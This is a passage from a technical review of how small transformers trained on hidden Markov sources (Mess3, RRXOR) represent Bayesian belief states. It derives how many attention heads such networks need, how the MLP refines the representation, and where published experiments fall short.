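In the four-layer Mess3 network, pushing the activations along the directions from ordinary regression hardly changed the output. Emneby and colleagues found that the regression plane was almost perpendicular (89.8°) to the plane they had trained for steering. The activations had a variance of only about $10^{-8}$ in the regression plane, compared with 9.7 in the steering plane.

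PCA avoids this error because it selects directions with large variance. But only an intervention can show that the MLP reads the beliefs from the plane that PCA finds, and the preprint reports no interventions.

Emneby and colleagues describe an intervention that would suit the single-layer network. They replace one input's component along a direction $\vec v$ with the component from another input, which changes the activation by

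$$\Delta\vec a=(\vec v\cdot\vec a_{\text{source}}-\vec v\cdot\vec a_{\text{base}})\,\vec v .$$

One could test the constrained update with two sequences of the same length that end in the same token, such as 0, 0, 2 and 1, 1, 2. Their embeddings at the last position are identical, so only the earlier tokens can make their residual streams differ there after attention. If the theory is right, that difference lies entirely in the belief plane. Replacing the first sequence's two coordinates in this plane with the second's should make the network give the second sequence's prediction, while replacing everything outside the plane should have no effect.

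This would test the plane but not how attention computes the position within it. To test that computation, one could replace the learned attention weights with the predicted ones and measure how much the loss rises, then repeat this with weights that decay at the filter's rate. In the running example, knowing the context lowers the loss by at most 0.035 bits per token, so the rise would have to be far smaller than that to support the theory. Comparison with an untrained network, which Abdullah X used as a control, would show how much of the cluster pattern comes from the architecture.

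### Replication

No one appears to have independently replicated the comparison between predicted and learned attention weights, OV vectors and embeddings on Mess3. The closest work is by Farrugia-Roberts, who reproduced the belief geometry in the last layer with a separate code base and measured the errors on 1,024 held-out sequences. But his networks had four layers, and he did not examine their attention patterns or the activations between attention and the MLP.

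Computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle to a replication. Farrugia-Roberts trained a larger network than Piotrowski and colleagues did, running 10 million steps of 64 sequences each in about 3.7 hours on a small slice of Google's specialised AI hardware. At that speed, the 1.5 million sequences in Piotrowski and colleagues' experiment would take about half a minute, so a replication could run dozens of seeds at every setting of $x$ and $\alpha$.

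## Working out how many attention heads are needed

One head can reproduce the constrained update only if the decay eigenvalue $\zeta=1-3x$ is not negative. In the Mess3 family, $x$ can be as large as 1/2, where the chance of staying in the same state, $1-2x$, reaches zero. The eigenvalue is negative when $x$ is above 1/3, so the single-head solution fails there.

### When a correction changes sign

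At $x=0.5$ the source always moves to one of the other two states, with equal probability. With $\alpha=0.6$, a first token of 0 raises the belief in state 0 to 0.6. If the observer ignores all later tokens, this belief falls to 0.2 after one move, which is below average because the source has left the state it was in. After the next two moves it is 0.4 and then 0.3. The eigenvalue is −0.5, so the correction from a token is multiplied by 1, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125 at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3.

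A head multiplies the same OV vector by a positive weight at every distance, so it cannot reverse the vector between one destination and the next. One head can still produce part of the required pattern, because the current token also contributes through its embedding, which attention does not weight. The embeddings could supply the 1, and a head with reversed OV vectors could supply the −0.5 and the −0.125. The positive corrections at distances 2, 4 and so on would still be missing. If the tokens were independent, these would make up 5% of the variance of the constrained beliefs. At $x=0.4$ the eigenvalue is −0.2 and the first missing term is only 0.04, so the need for a second head grows gradually as $x$ rises above $1/3$.

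At $x=1/3$, every entry of the transition matrix is 1/3, so a single move erases all information about the previous state. Each token has probability 1/3 whatever came before, and no network can get the loss below 1.585 bits. The factor $\zeta$ in the formula for the OV vectors is zero, so the head adds nothing to the belief plane wherever it attends.

### Dividing the distances between two heads

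For negative $\zeta$, Piotrowski and colleagues give one head the even distances and the other the odd ones. For every earlier position $s<d$,

$$A^{(1)}_{d,s}\,f(\vec v^{\,(1)}_s)=\begin{cases}|\zeta|^{d-s}\,\vec\delta_{z_s}&d-s\text{ even}\\0&d-s\text{ odd}\end{cases}\qquad A^{(2)}_{d,s}\,f(\vec v^{\,(2)}_s)=\begin{cases}0&d-s\text{ even}\\-|\zeta|^{d-s}\,\vec\delta_{z_s}&d-s\text{ odd}\end{cases}$$

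The OV vectors of the two heads point in opposite directions. Within each head, the weight on a source is multiplied by $\zeta^2$ every two steps, which is 1/4 at $x=0.5$.

Each head's weights must still sum to one at every destination. The following table gives a solution for $x=0.5$ in which the first head also handles the current token, at distance zero.

| Destination | Head 1, weights on positions 1, 2, 3, … | Head 2, weights on positions 1, 2, 3, … |
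|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.75 | 0.25, 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 5 | 0.0625, 0, 0.1875, 0, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.75, 0 |

Each head's OV vectors are multiples of $\vec\delta_z$. For head 1, the multiple is 1 at the first two positions and 1.33 at later ones. For head 2, it is −0.5 at the first two positions and −0.67 at later ones. At destination 4, multiplying the attention weights by these vectors gives multiples of −0.125, 0.25, −0.5 and 1 for the four tokens, as the constrained update requires.

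Position 1 is again a special case because head 2 can attend only to that position itself. The head therefore subtracts half the correction, and the embedding there has to add it back. No other embedding in this solution has a component in the belief plane. Additive embeddings cannot make that exception for one position, so a real network must either use a slightly different solution or have some error near the start.

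Softmax can't produce exact zeros either, but it can come close. Suppose one coordinate of the place vectors is +1 at odd positions and −1 at even positions. Multiplying its values at the source and destination gives +1 for even distances and −1 for odd ones. If head 1 adds twice this product to its scores, the exponentials at odd distances shrink by a factor of $e^{4}$, or about 55, relative to those at even distances. Head 2 can subtract twice the product to shrink those at even distances instead.

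### Other ways to divide the work

The even–odd split is not the only solution. If both heads put extra weight on the same source, the extra contributions cancel as long as the heads' OV vectors have the same length. For example, head 2 could attend to all distances and contribute $-|\zeta|^n$ at distance $n$, while head 1 contributed $2|\zeta|^n$ at even distances only, and the sum would be the same. Each head's weights would still shrink by a factor of $\zeta^2$ every two steps, so measuring that factor would not distinguish the two solutions. One would have to check whether head 2 gives even distances almost no weight.

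Piotrowski and colleagues claim only that their split "naturally" accommodates the update. Because the split avoids wasting attention on contributions that cancel, the OV vectors can be shorter. But the team trained without weight decay, which would have penalised large weights directly.

The opposite directions of the OV vectors, however, follow from the equations. Suppose the two heads' vectors for some token did not lie on one line. Then $\vec\delta_z$ could be written as a combination of them in exactly one way, and the attention weights at distance $n$ would have to be the coefficients times $\zeta^n$. Since $\zeta^n$ alternates in sign, at least one head would need negative weights, which attention cannot produce. So the vectors must lie on one line, and they must point in opposite directions to supply both signs.

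### One head against two in trained networks

Piotrowski and colleagues varied the number of heads and layers across several Mess3 settings and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the network's excess loss over the optimal predictor. At $x=0.5$, networks with one head formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted less well. With two heads, the geometry closely matched the exact beliefs. The heads placed the tokens at opposite poles of the triangle, as the argument above requires. When they multiplied each head's attention weights by the length of its OV vectors and subtracted one head's result from the other's, they got the predicted oscillation. One layer with two heads was enough for a low divergence at every setting they tested.

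Context improves prediction very little on these sources. A network that ignored its input and gave each token probability 1/3 would have a divergence of only about 0.01 bits at $x=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.6$, and less than 0.001 bits at $\alpha=0.2$. A low divergence alone is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the update, and the geometry is better evidence. The opposed OV vectors are also evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that a second head helps only by adding capacity.

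Piotrowski and colleagues suspect that the oscillation is also why the activations at $x=0.5$ occupy extra dimensions. One possible reason is that the place vectors must distinguish odd positions from even ones for the heads to separate the distances, which would add variation unrelated to beliefs.

### Sources with several eigenvalues

The same reasoning gives a rule for counting heads on other sources, as long as attention depends only on distance and the transition matrix is diagonalizable. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ be the different eigenvalues, other than 1 and 0, that appear in the tokens' corrections. At distance $n$, attention has to multiply the parts of a correction by the list

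$$\vec e(n)=(\lambda_1^n,\;\lambda_2^n,\;\dots,\;\lambda_k^n).$$

Each head has a fixed list $\vec w_h$, which gives the strength and sign with which its OV vectors carry each part. The head multiplies this list by a single non-negative number $a_h(n)$, its weight at distance $n$ after allowing for the lengths of its vectors. The heads together must satisfy

$$\vec e(n)=\sum_h a_h(n)\,\vec w_h\qquad\text{for } n=1,2,3,\dots$$

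The number of heads needed for the source is the smallest number of lists $\vec w_h$ that makes this possible. It is at least $k$, because the powers of $k$ different numbers are linearly independent. A repeated eigenvalue doesn't require an extra head, so one head can handle both dimensions of the Mess3 triangle. A single negative eigenvalue requires two heads, one for each sign.

### A pre-registered test of head sharing

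Adam Shai of Simplex published a prediction about such sources before running the experiment. He planned to run two independent Mess3 processes side by side, combine each pair of their tokens into one token, and train transformers on the result. The table compares his predictions with the counting rule.

| Decay eigenvalues of the two processes | Heads in the prediction | Heads by the counting rule |
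|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 and −0.3 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.7 and −0.7 | 2 | 2 |

Two processes with equal eigenvalues can share a head because the same attention weights suit both. For eigenvalues of 0.7 and 0.3, Shai expected the heads to separate, one with weights that fade as $0.7^n$ and the other as $0.3^n$. The equations require two heads here but don't require this separation. The first head's weights could instead be $0.7^n-0.3^n$, or 0.40, 0.40 and 0.32 at the first three distances, if the second head also carried the first process at full strength, because the two heads' weights would then add up to $0.7^n$. So if we found pure exponentials, we would learn something about training as well as about the arithmetic of attention.

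In the third case, Shai expected one head for the 0.7 process and two for the −0.3 process. But two heads can do all the work if both carry the first process in the same direction and the second process in opposite directions. Their weights are then

$$a_1(n)=\tfrac12\big[0.7^n+(-0.3)^n\big],\qquad a_2(n)=\tfrac12\big[0.7^n-(-0.3)^n\big].$$

These are 0.20 and 0.50 at distance 1, 0.29 and 0.20 at distance 2, and 0.158 and 0.185 at distance 3. They are never negative, because $0.7^n$ is always larger than $0.3^n$. Their sum gives the weights for the first process, and their difference gives those for the second. Replacing −0.3 with −0.7 turns the formula into Shai's solution for the fourth case, where one head attends to even distances and the other to odd ones. Training a network with exactly two heads on the third source would show whether gradient descent can find the arrangement given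 above for that source.

This saving requires the positive eigenvalue to be at least as large in magnitude as the negative one. If the eigenvalues were 0.2 and −0.4, two heads could match the update over a short context only by making large contributions that almost cancel, so using a third head would be more practical.

The fourth case also needs different numbers, because an eigenvalue of −0.7 would require a negative probability of staying in the same state. In a Mess3 process, $x$ cannot exceed 1/2, so the decay eigenvalue cannot fall below −0.5. Eigenvalues of 0.4 and −0.4, from $x=0.2$ and $x\approx0.467$, would test the same idea.

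All four predictions assume that the network tracks the two processes separately. If it tracked one belief over all nine pairs of hidden states, the products of the eigenvalues would also matter. For two processes that each have eigenvalue 0.7, this would add a term that decays as $0.49^n$, so one head would no longer be enough.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for separate tracking in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained four-layer transformers on five independent processes at once, three of them Mess3, with one token for each combination of outputs. Tracking a joint belief would take 242 dimensions, while tracking the processes separately would take 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. The separation was already present in the token embeddings, before any attention layer, so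 the first heads could use it. But these experiments measured the dimensions of the activations, not how the heads divided the processes.

Simplex does not appear to have published the outcome of the head-sharing test. Its July 2025 progress report repeats the general claim that heads work on separate eigenvalues but gives no result for pairs of processes.

### Complex eigenvalues

A source that tends to cycle through its states in one direction can have complex eigenvalues, which come in pairs $\rho e^{i\theta}$ and $\rho e^{-i\theta}$. Each move of the source then shrinks a correction by a factor of $\rho$ and rotates it by $\theta$ in a plane. Mess3 has only real eigenvalues because its transition matrix is symmetric.

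A small change to the running example produces such a pair. The source now moves from state 0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 0 with probability 0.7, and stays put or moves the other way with probability 0.15 each. A correction still shrinks by a factor of 0.55 per step, but it also turns through 120°. A 0 is evidence for state 0 now, state 1 after one step and state 2 after two, so its successive corrections are $\vec\delta_0$, $0.55\,\vec\delta_1$, $0.30\,\vec\delta_2$ and then $0.17\,\vec\delta_0$.

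Two heads cannot produce this sequence, because non-negative combinations of two vectors cover at most half the plane, and three directions 120° apart do not fit in half a plane. Three heads are enough. Each can attend to every third distance, with the three heads' OV vectors for the same token 120° apart and attention weights that are multiplied by $0.55^3\approx0.17$ every three steps.

For other angles, the heads can use the weights

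$$a_h(n)=\tfrac23\,\rho^n\big[1+\cos(n\theta-\phi_h)\big],\qquad \phi_h=0^\circ,\,120^\circ,\,240^\circ,$$

with OV vectors of equal length at the angles $\phi_h$ from the token's own correction. (This assumes coordinates in which the turning is circular.) The 1 in the brackets keeps the weights from becoming negative, and its contributions cancel because the three vectors add up to zero. Each head's attention is then a fading wave, a third of a cycle out of step with the other two. If the rotation is so slow that the context ends before a correction has turned through half a circle, two heads can do the job.

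### More heads than the source requires

The caveat from Piotrowski and colleagues about layers with many heads probably arises because spare heads allow many different solutions, even on the running example. Two heads could attend in the same way and have OV vectors 30° to either side of the token's correction, so that only the sum of the vectors was parallel to the correction. Alternatively, one head could attend mostly to recent tokens and another to older ones, so that neither head's weights faded by 0.55 per step.

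If attention still computes the constrained update, the total contribution from each earlier position does not change:

$$\sum_h A^{(h)}_{d,s}\,f(\vec v^{\,(h)}_s)=\vec\delta_{z_s}T^{\,d-s}\qquad\text{for } s<d .$$

A test of the theory in a network with many heads should add up the heads' contributions from each source position before comparing the sums with the prediction.

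## How the MLP and later layers refine the representation

After attention, the residual stream of a single-layer network represents beliefs that still need correcting, because attention adds up the evidence from each token independently of the other tokens. Only the MLP can then correct them, and it works on each position separately. Piotrowski and colleagues describe what it learns on Mess3 as a continuous, nonlinear warping that stretches some parts of the intermediate fractal and compresses others until the fractal matches the exact beliefs.

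### Bending the triangle

In the running example, the MLP has to compress the corners most. Between a run of three 0s and an endless run, the constrained belief in state 0 rises by 0.099 but the exact belief rises by only 0.030, so the MLP must shrink this part of the figure to less than a third of its length.

The MLP has to bend the sides of the intermediate figure. Long contexts of only 0s and 1s all lie on one straight side, where the constrained belief in state 2 is 0.037 whatever the order of the tokens. The exact belief in state 2 is about 0.09 at the two ends of that side and about 0.14 near its middle, so the MLP must push the middle inwards.

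How much the MLP has to bend the representation depends on the source. At $\alpha=0.4$ the two figures nearly coincide, so the MLP needs to change little. At $\alpha=1$ it would have to collapse a fractal into three points, one for each possible current token.

This refinement improves the predictions only slightly. If the network in the running example predicted directly from the constrained beliefs, it would lose 0.0016 bits per token on an endless run of 0s and 0.00035 bits after the sequence 0, 1. Training still produces the corrected figure, so gradient descent must be responding to differences of about a thousandth of a bit.

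Strictly, the loss is lowest when the logits equal the logarithms of the token probabilities up to a shared constant. In the running example, the probabilities stay between 0.28 and 0.44. Over that range, the logarithm differs from a straight line by at most 6% of its total change, so an MLP that produces nearly correct logits also produces something close to a flat triangle of beliefs.

Piotrowski and colleagues plot the predicted and measured figures side by side for several values of $x$ and $\alpha$, before and after the MLP, and judge the match close. They observe that distinct regions stay well separated after the warping, but they give no formula for it and leave a full mathematical description to future work.

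The variance figures suggest that the MLP does more than warp the triangle. The table gives the share of variance for each of the first three principal components.

| Source | Before the MLP | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| $x=0.15$, $\alpha=0.6$ | 46.5%, 42.5%, 9.7% | 49.5%, 27.3%, 21.3% |
| $x=0.15$, $\alpha=0.2$ | 54.1%, 33.6%, 9.1% | 96.2%, 2.1%, 1.2% |
| $x=0.5$, $\alpha=0.6$ | 40.7%, 39.5%, 8.9% | 46.0%, 25.0%, 17.6% |
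| $x=0.5$, $\alpha=0.2$ | 52.7%, 32.5%, 6.5% | 65.0%, 20.9%, 11.0% |

The beliefs should occupy two components with about equal variance. Before the MLP, the first two are the natural candidates. After it, the second and third components are closer in variance than the first and second in all four networks. This may be because the MLP adds a large component that treats the three tokens alike, such as the position in the sequence or the distance of the belief from the centre of the triangle. The beliefs would then occupy mainly the second and third components. This is a guess from the variances alone, and averaging the activations over relabelled versions of each sequence would test it.

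### When a map of the plane is enough

Warping the belief plane can give the right answer only if the constrained point contains enough information. Any such map gives two contexts with the same constrained point the same belief, even if their exact beliefs differ.

When the decay eigenvalue $\zeta$ is below 1/2, this problem does not arise. Take two contexts of the same length, of which only one ends in a 0. The last token adds 1 to the discounted count of 0s in that context and nothing in the other. All the earlier tokens together can change the difference by at most

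$$\zeta+\zeta^2+\zeta^3+\dots=\frac{\zeta}{1-\zeta},$$

which is less than 1 if $\zeta<1/2$. The constrained point therefore reveals the last token. Subtracting that token's correction and dividing by $\zeta$ gives the previous constrained point, which reveals the token before, and so on back to the start. Since the point identifies the whole context, some function of the point gives the exact belief. The same argument works for negative eigenvalues, with absolute values in the sum.

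When $\zeta$ is above 1/2, or $x$ is below 1/6, the regions for different last tokens overlap. In the running example, $\zeta=0.55$, and each pair of the three triangles overlaps in a small triangle whose sides are a tenth as long as those of the whole figure. If tokens were independent and equally likely, about 9% of long contexts would fall in these overlaps. The exact beliefs for different last tokens do not overlap at these parameters, because their triangles meet only at the tips.

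The next table shows two pairs of contexts from the overlap. Exchanging 0s and 1s turns one context of each pair into the other.

| Context | Constrained belief in states 0, 1, 2 | Exact belief in states 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.464, 0.472, 0.064 | 0.441, 0.412, 0.147 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.472, 0.464, 0.064 | 0.412, 0.441, 0.147 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.4811, 0.4805, 0.0384 | 0.442, 0.413, 0.145 |
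| 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.4805, 0.4811, 0.0384 | 0.413, 0.442, 0.145 |

A map of the plane would have to swap the first two points and move them almost four times as far apart, while moving the other two about fifty times as far apart without swapping them. Such a map exists in principle, because no two finite contexts land on exactly the same point at $\zeta=0.55$, but it would be far too jagged for a small MLP to learn.

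The MLP can get around this by reading the current token from its embedding, which is still in the residual stream and can differ between tokens in directions outside the belief plane. In the running example, the components after the first three hold only 1.4% of the variance before the MLP, so this signal is probably weak, but the MLP's weights can amplify it.

Knowing the current token removes most of the ambiguity, and the rest concerns the token before it. Appending a 2 to each of the first two contexts in the table makes both end in the same token and reduces the difference between their exact beliefs in state 0 from 0.029 to 0.011. An MLP that receives only the current token and the constrained point still cannot separate the two contexts with a smooth map.

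Training puts little pressure on the network to distinguish the first two contexts in the table. Giving both the same prediction, halfway between the correct ones, would increase the loss by about 0.00004 bits. So the claim by Piotrowski and colleagues that the warping preserves the figure's topology cannot be exactly right for a map of the plane at $x=0.15$, but the error would hardly show in the loss or in a plot.

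Merging predictions increases the loss more when the source rarely changes state. At $x=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.85$, the values Shai and colleagues used in their 2024 experiment, $\zeta$ is 0.85 and all three triangles share a large central region. The contexts 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, 1 are then only 0.6% of a side length apart, but the first makes state 0 more likely (0.542 against 0.427) and the second makes state 1 more likely by the same margin. Merging their predictions would increase the loss by about 0.005 bits, a hundred times as much as in the running example.

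### What another attention layer can add

Piotrowski and colleagues added multi-layer networks for the ICML version. According to the abstract, the first attention layer in these networks still carries out the constrained update, and later layers refine the representation.

The exact update itself shows what kind of refinement later layers could make. Write $\vec b_d$ for the exact belief at position $d$ minus 1/3 in each entry, and $R_z$ for the operation that exchanges the entries of the two states other than $z$. Expanding Bayes' rule to second order in the strength of the evidence, $c=\alpha-\beta$, gives

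$$\vec b_d\approx\zeta\,\vec b_{d-1}+\vec\delta_{z_d}+c\,\zeta\,R_{z_d}\vec b_{d-1}.$$

The first two terms together make up the constrained update. The third depends jointly on the current token and the previous belief, so the first attention layer cannot include it.

$R_1$ exchanges states 0 and 2, and an example shows why. Suppose the observer expects state 0 and then sees a 1. The 1 is evidence against both states, but Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so it takes more belief away from the likelier state 0 than the constrained update does. Part of that belief ends up in state 2.

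With weak evidence the extra term removes most of the error. At $x=0.15$ and $\alpha=0.4$, the sequence 0, 1 gives these beliefs:

| Method | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained update | 0.3367 | 0.3817 | 0.2817 |
| With the second-order term | 0.3348 | 0.3798 | 0.2853 |
| Exact update | 0.3348 | 0.3801 | 0.2851 |

An MLP can compute the term at its own position, because the current token and the constrained belief $\vec r_s$ together determine the previous constrained belief. But every earlier position needed a correction of its own, and those corrections also affect the current belief. Adding them all up gives

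$$\vec b_d\approx(\vec r_d-\pi)+\sum_{s=2}^{d}\zeta^{\,d-s}\,c\,\zeta\,R_{z_s}(\vec r_{s-1}-\pi).$$

The sum has the same form as the one in the first layer, with a vector from each source position that fades by a factor of $\zeta$ per step. This suggests that in a two-layer network, the first attention layer collects the corrections from single tokens, the first MLP computes how the token at each position interacts with earlier evidence, and the second attention layer collects the results. The second layer's attention weights would again fade by a factor of 0.55 per step at $x=0.15$. In a one-layer network, the MLP at the last position must reconstruct the earlier corrections from a single point, which it cannot do reliably near the overlaps.

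At the strength of evidence in the running example, a network should not use the second-order term at full size. The full term improves the belief after 0, 1, but after 0, 0 it raises the belief in state 0 to 0.805, which is further from the exact value of 0.735 than the constrained value of 0.747 is. Higher-order terms would lower it again. A trained network would more likely learn a reduced version of the term, so it is more useful to measure the decay factor in the second layer than the size of the correction.

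Extra depth helps little on Mess3, since one layer with two heads was enough at every setting that Piotrowski and colleagues tested. Only about a thousandth of a bit is left to gain after the first attention layer, so the loss alone can hardly show what a second layer contributes.

### Refinement over a long training run

Farrugia-Roberts asked whether the smooth performance gains from more training reflect equally smooth changes in a network's internal structure. He used one four-layer architecture with about 142,000 parameters and varied only the training time. At his Mess3 settings, $\alpha=0.85$ and $x=0.05$, the first attention layer leaves far more to correct than in the running example. For an endless run of 0s, the constrained formula would give state 0 a "probability" of 3.8.

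He claims a rough power law for the loss and the decoding error only over about the first 30 million steps, and he notes that the slopes of the curves seem to change several times. Most of his runs last ten million steps, or 640 million sequences, and there are only 59,049 possible sequences of ten tokens. By then the network has trained on nearly all the common ones thousands of times, so the late improvement comes from refining its predictions on sequences it has already seen.

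In Farrugia-Roberts's longest run, the decoding error began to rise at about 50 million steps. Before it began to level off, he developed a model in which the network settles near the exact beliefs, and used it to predict the levelling off. That prediction is stronger evidence for the model than an explanation fitted afterwards would be.

A one-layer network limited to a smooth map of the constrained plane would also settle near the exact beliefs without reaching them. Overlap between contexts could impose the same kind of limit on deeper networks, though a four-layer network has many ways to avoid it. Farrugia-Roberts decoded beliefs only from the last layer, so his results do not show which layers refine the representation. Fitting the same regression after each attention layer and each MLP, at several points in training, would show whether early layers settle first while later ones continue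 to adjust.

### A source that changes with every sequence

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave transformers a harder version of the task. Every training sequence came from a new HMM with five hidden states, five tokens and randomly drawn probabilities. Each sequence began with ten header tokens describing the HMM, followed by 20 observations. Because the decay eigenvalue and the meaning of each token changed from one sequence to the next, the network could not store them in its weights, as it can on Mess3.

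They scored the network by comparing the entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, with that of the exact Bayesian answer. The error was the absolute difference between the two at each position, averaged over positions. A transformer with a reported 2.68 million parameters had an average error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length. An MLP of similar size, which received the whole context at once and had no attention, had an error of 0.41 bits.

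They also tested the transformer on sequences longer than any in training and compared it with a second transformer trained without attention in its top two layers.

| Observations | Full transformer | No attention in the top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (training length) | 0.000075 bits | 0.0016 bits |
| 30 | 0.0125 bits | 0.555 bits |
| 50 | 0.0288 bits | 1.79 bits |

Agarwal and colleagues take the gradual rise in the full transformer's error as strong evidence that it has learned a recursive update that works at any position. Averaging over all positions understates the error at the new ones. If the first 20 positions kept their error of 0.000075 bits, positions 21 to 30 must have averaged about 0.037 bits, which is roughly 500 times as much but still far below the MLP's error.

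Recursion is also not the only algorithm that would work on longer sequences. In a random five-state HMM of this kind, information about the hidden state typically shrinks to about 40% or less with each step, so only about a ten-thousandth is left after ten steps. A network that used only the last ten observations at every position would therefore be almost exact at any length. Akman and colleagues' construction shows that stacked attention layers can compute the exact update over such a window, at least when the source is known, and the transformer here had nine layers.

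Agarwal and colleagues state that the network used a learned vector for each absolute position. Training on 20 observations would never adjust the vectors for later positions, and the paper does not explain how the network handles them. The second transformer may therefore have collapsed because of these untrained vectors, not because Bayesian updating failed. Its error of 1.79 bits is much worse than the MLP's and close to 2.32 bits, the largest possible entropy for five outcomes.

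Other details make the headline figure hard to interpret:

- Nine layers of the stated width would have about 7.1 million parameters in their attention and MLP matrices alone, and not 2.68 million.
- A comparison between architectures in the same paper gives a transformer with 2.7 million parameters an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times the headline error. The only explanation is that the better network was "task-optimized".
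- In one place the network predicts the next observation, and in another the hidden state. If training supplied the correct distribution over hidden states, the experiment would say little about whether next-token prediction produces beliefs.

### Which layers do the work

Agarwal and colleagues propose that the layers work in three stages: the first layer sets up a separate direction for each hypothesis, the middle layers weigh the hypotheses against the evidence, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise. In all three stages, attention retrieves the relevant information and the MLPs do most of the numerical updating.

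Most of the support comes from a different task, in which the network works out a random one-to-one pairing of 20 symbols from examples. Removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold. But the error started at 0.003 bits, so a tenfold rise brings it to only about 0.03 bits, and almost any damage to a network this accurate might cause that. The evidence on the MLPs comes from a linear readout of the correct entropy, trained on the activations before each component and applied to the activations after it. The direction of the effect is unclear because the caption to this result defines a negative change as an improvement but also describes positive values as a reduction in error.

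On Mess3, attention does more of the computation, adding up the evidence and leaving the MLP only a correction. This difference may come from the tasks. When the source is fixed, the OV vectors can encode the evidence from each token, and the attention pattern can encode how quickly that evidence fades. When the source changes with every sequence, the network has to combine each observation with probabilities from the header, which requires products that a fixed OV vector cannot supply. The derivation for Mess3, in which attention depends only on distance, therefore does not apply to the experiment of Agarwal and colleagues.

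### Correct probabilities and the mechanism behind them

Entropy is a weak test even of the output. On Mess3, a network that exchanged the probabilities of 0 and 1 in every prediction would have an entropy error of exactly zero. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that different distributions can share the same entropy, and they also compare the full distributions. For the HMM task they report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute differences between the probabilities, of 0.018. These two figures conflict. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to

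$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\times0.00011}\approx0.0074,$$

and the limit also holds for averages over the same predictions. Leaving out the factor of one half in the distance would raise the limit only to 0.015.

Even a perfect match of the full distributions would not identify the mechanism, because the best possible predictions depend only on the source. Agarwal and colleagues also trained Mamba, which carries a running state from token to token and has no attention, on the same HMM task. Its entropy error was 0.024 bits, half that of the comparison transformer, and they conclude that it works in a qualitatively different way. They also renumbered the hidden states in each HMM and found that the transformer's error stayed the same. This rules out a network that attaches meaning to particular state numbers, but any accurate predictor would pass this test, whatever its mechanism.

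In the single-layer experiments, Piotrowski and colleagues recorded the activations halfway through the computation. This is an advantage because networks that discount old evidence at different rates could make nearly the same predictions after an MLP's corrections, but their attention weights would still differ.

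## A source on which the derivation fails

RRXOR, short for random-random-XOR, repeatedly emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. Every third token is therefore fully predictable if you know where the triples begin. The constrained belief update misses this structure because, when applied to RRXOR, it gives earlier tokens no influence.

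### Five states and 36 beliefs

The source has five hidden states. In state S it is about to start a new triple. After the first random bit it is in A0 or A1, depending on the bit. After the second it is in D0 if the next bit will be 0, or D1 if it will be 1. After that third bit it returns to S.

An observer who has seen nothing gives S a probability of 1/3 and each of the other states 1/6. To become certain of the state, the observer has to work out which of three possible alignments divides the tokens into triples. Each alignment requires every third token to be the XOR of the two before it, and one violation rules that alignment out permanently.

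| Tokens so far | Exact belief in S, A0, A1, D0, D1 | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1/3, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 5/8 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1/2, 0, 0, 1/2 | 1/4 |

RRXOR has only 36 beliefs, whereas Mess3 has infinitely many. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part II* (2017) divides the 36 into 31 transient states of uncertainty and five recurrent states. They include one belief before any token and two after the first. From then on, the belief depends on which alignments are still possible, their relative weights, the last token and whether the last two tokens match. This gives 12 beliefs while all three alignments are possible, 16 while two are, and five once the observer knows the state.

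### The cancellation

The derivation needs the correction that a single token justifies. For a 0, Bayes' rule gives the second row of the table, and subtracting the starting belief leaves

$$\vec\delta_0=\left(0,\ \tfrac16,\ -\tfrac16,\ 0,\ 0\right).$$

The 0 raises the probability of A0 by 1/6 and lowers that of A1 by 1/6. But A0 and A1 both lead to D0 or D1 with equal probability, so after one more move the two changes cancel exactly:

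$$\vec\delta_0\,T=\tfrac16\left(0,0,0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac16\left(0,0,0,\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)=0 .$$

The correction for a 1 is the same with the signs reversed, and it cancels too. Both corrections belong entirely to the eigenvalue 0 of the transition matrix. The three-step cycle produces the other eigenvalues, which are 1 and a complex pair of size 1.

For every earlier position, the equation that fixed the OV vectors on Mess3 now reads

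$$A_{d,s}\,f(\vec v_s)=0\qquad\text{for } s<d .$$

Softmax weights are never zero, so any OV vector that a later position can read must be zero in the belief space. The embeddings alone must supply the correction for the current token, and the rule for counting heads gives zero heads. After the context 0, 1, the constrained belief is (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6), which gives each token probability 1/2. The prediction is the same after every other context.

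This raises the loss far more than the approximation did on Mess3. The constrained update has a loss of one bit per token. An ideal predictor that knows the alignment has a loss of one bit on each random token and zero on the third, an average of 2/3 of a bit. Context can therefore reduce the loss by 1/3 of a bit per token, about ten times the most it could in the running example. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes the general effect, in which regularities that an observer misses appear as randomness.

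### What single-token corrections miss

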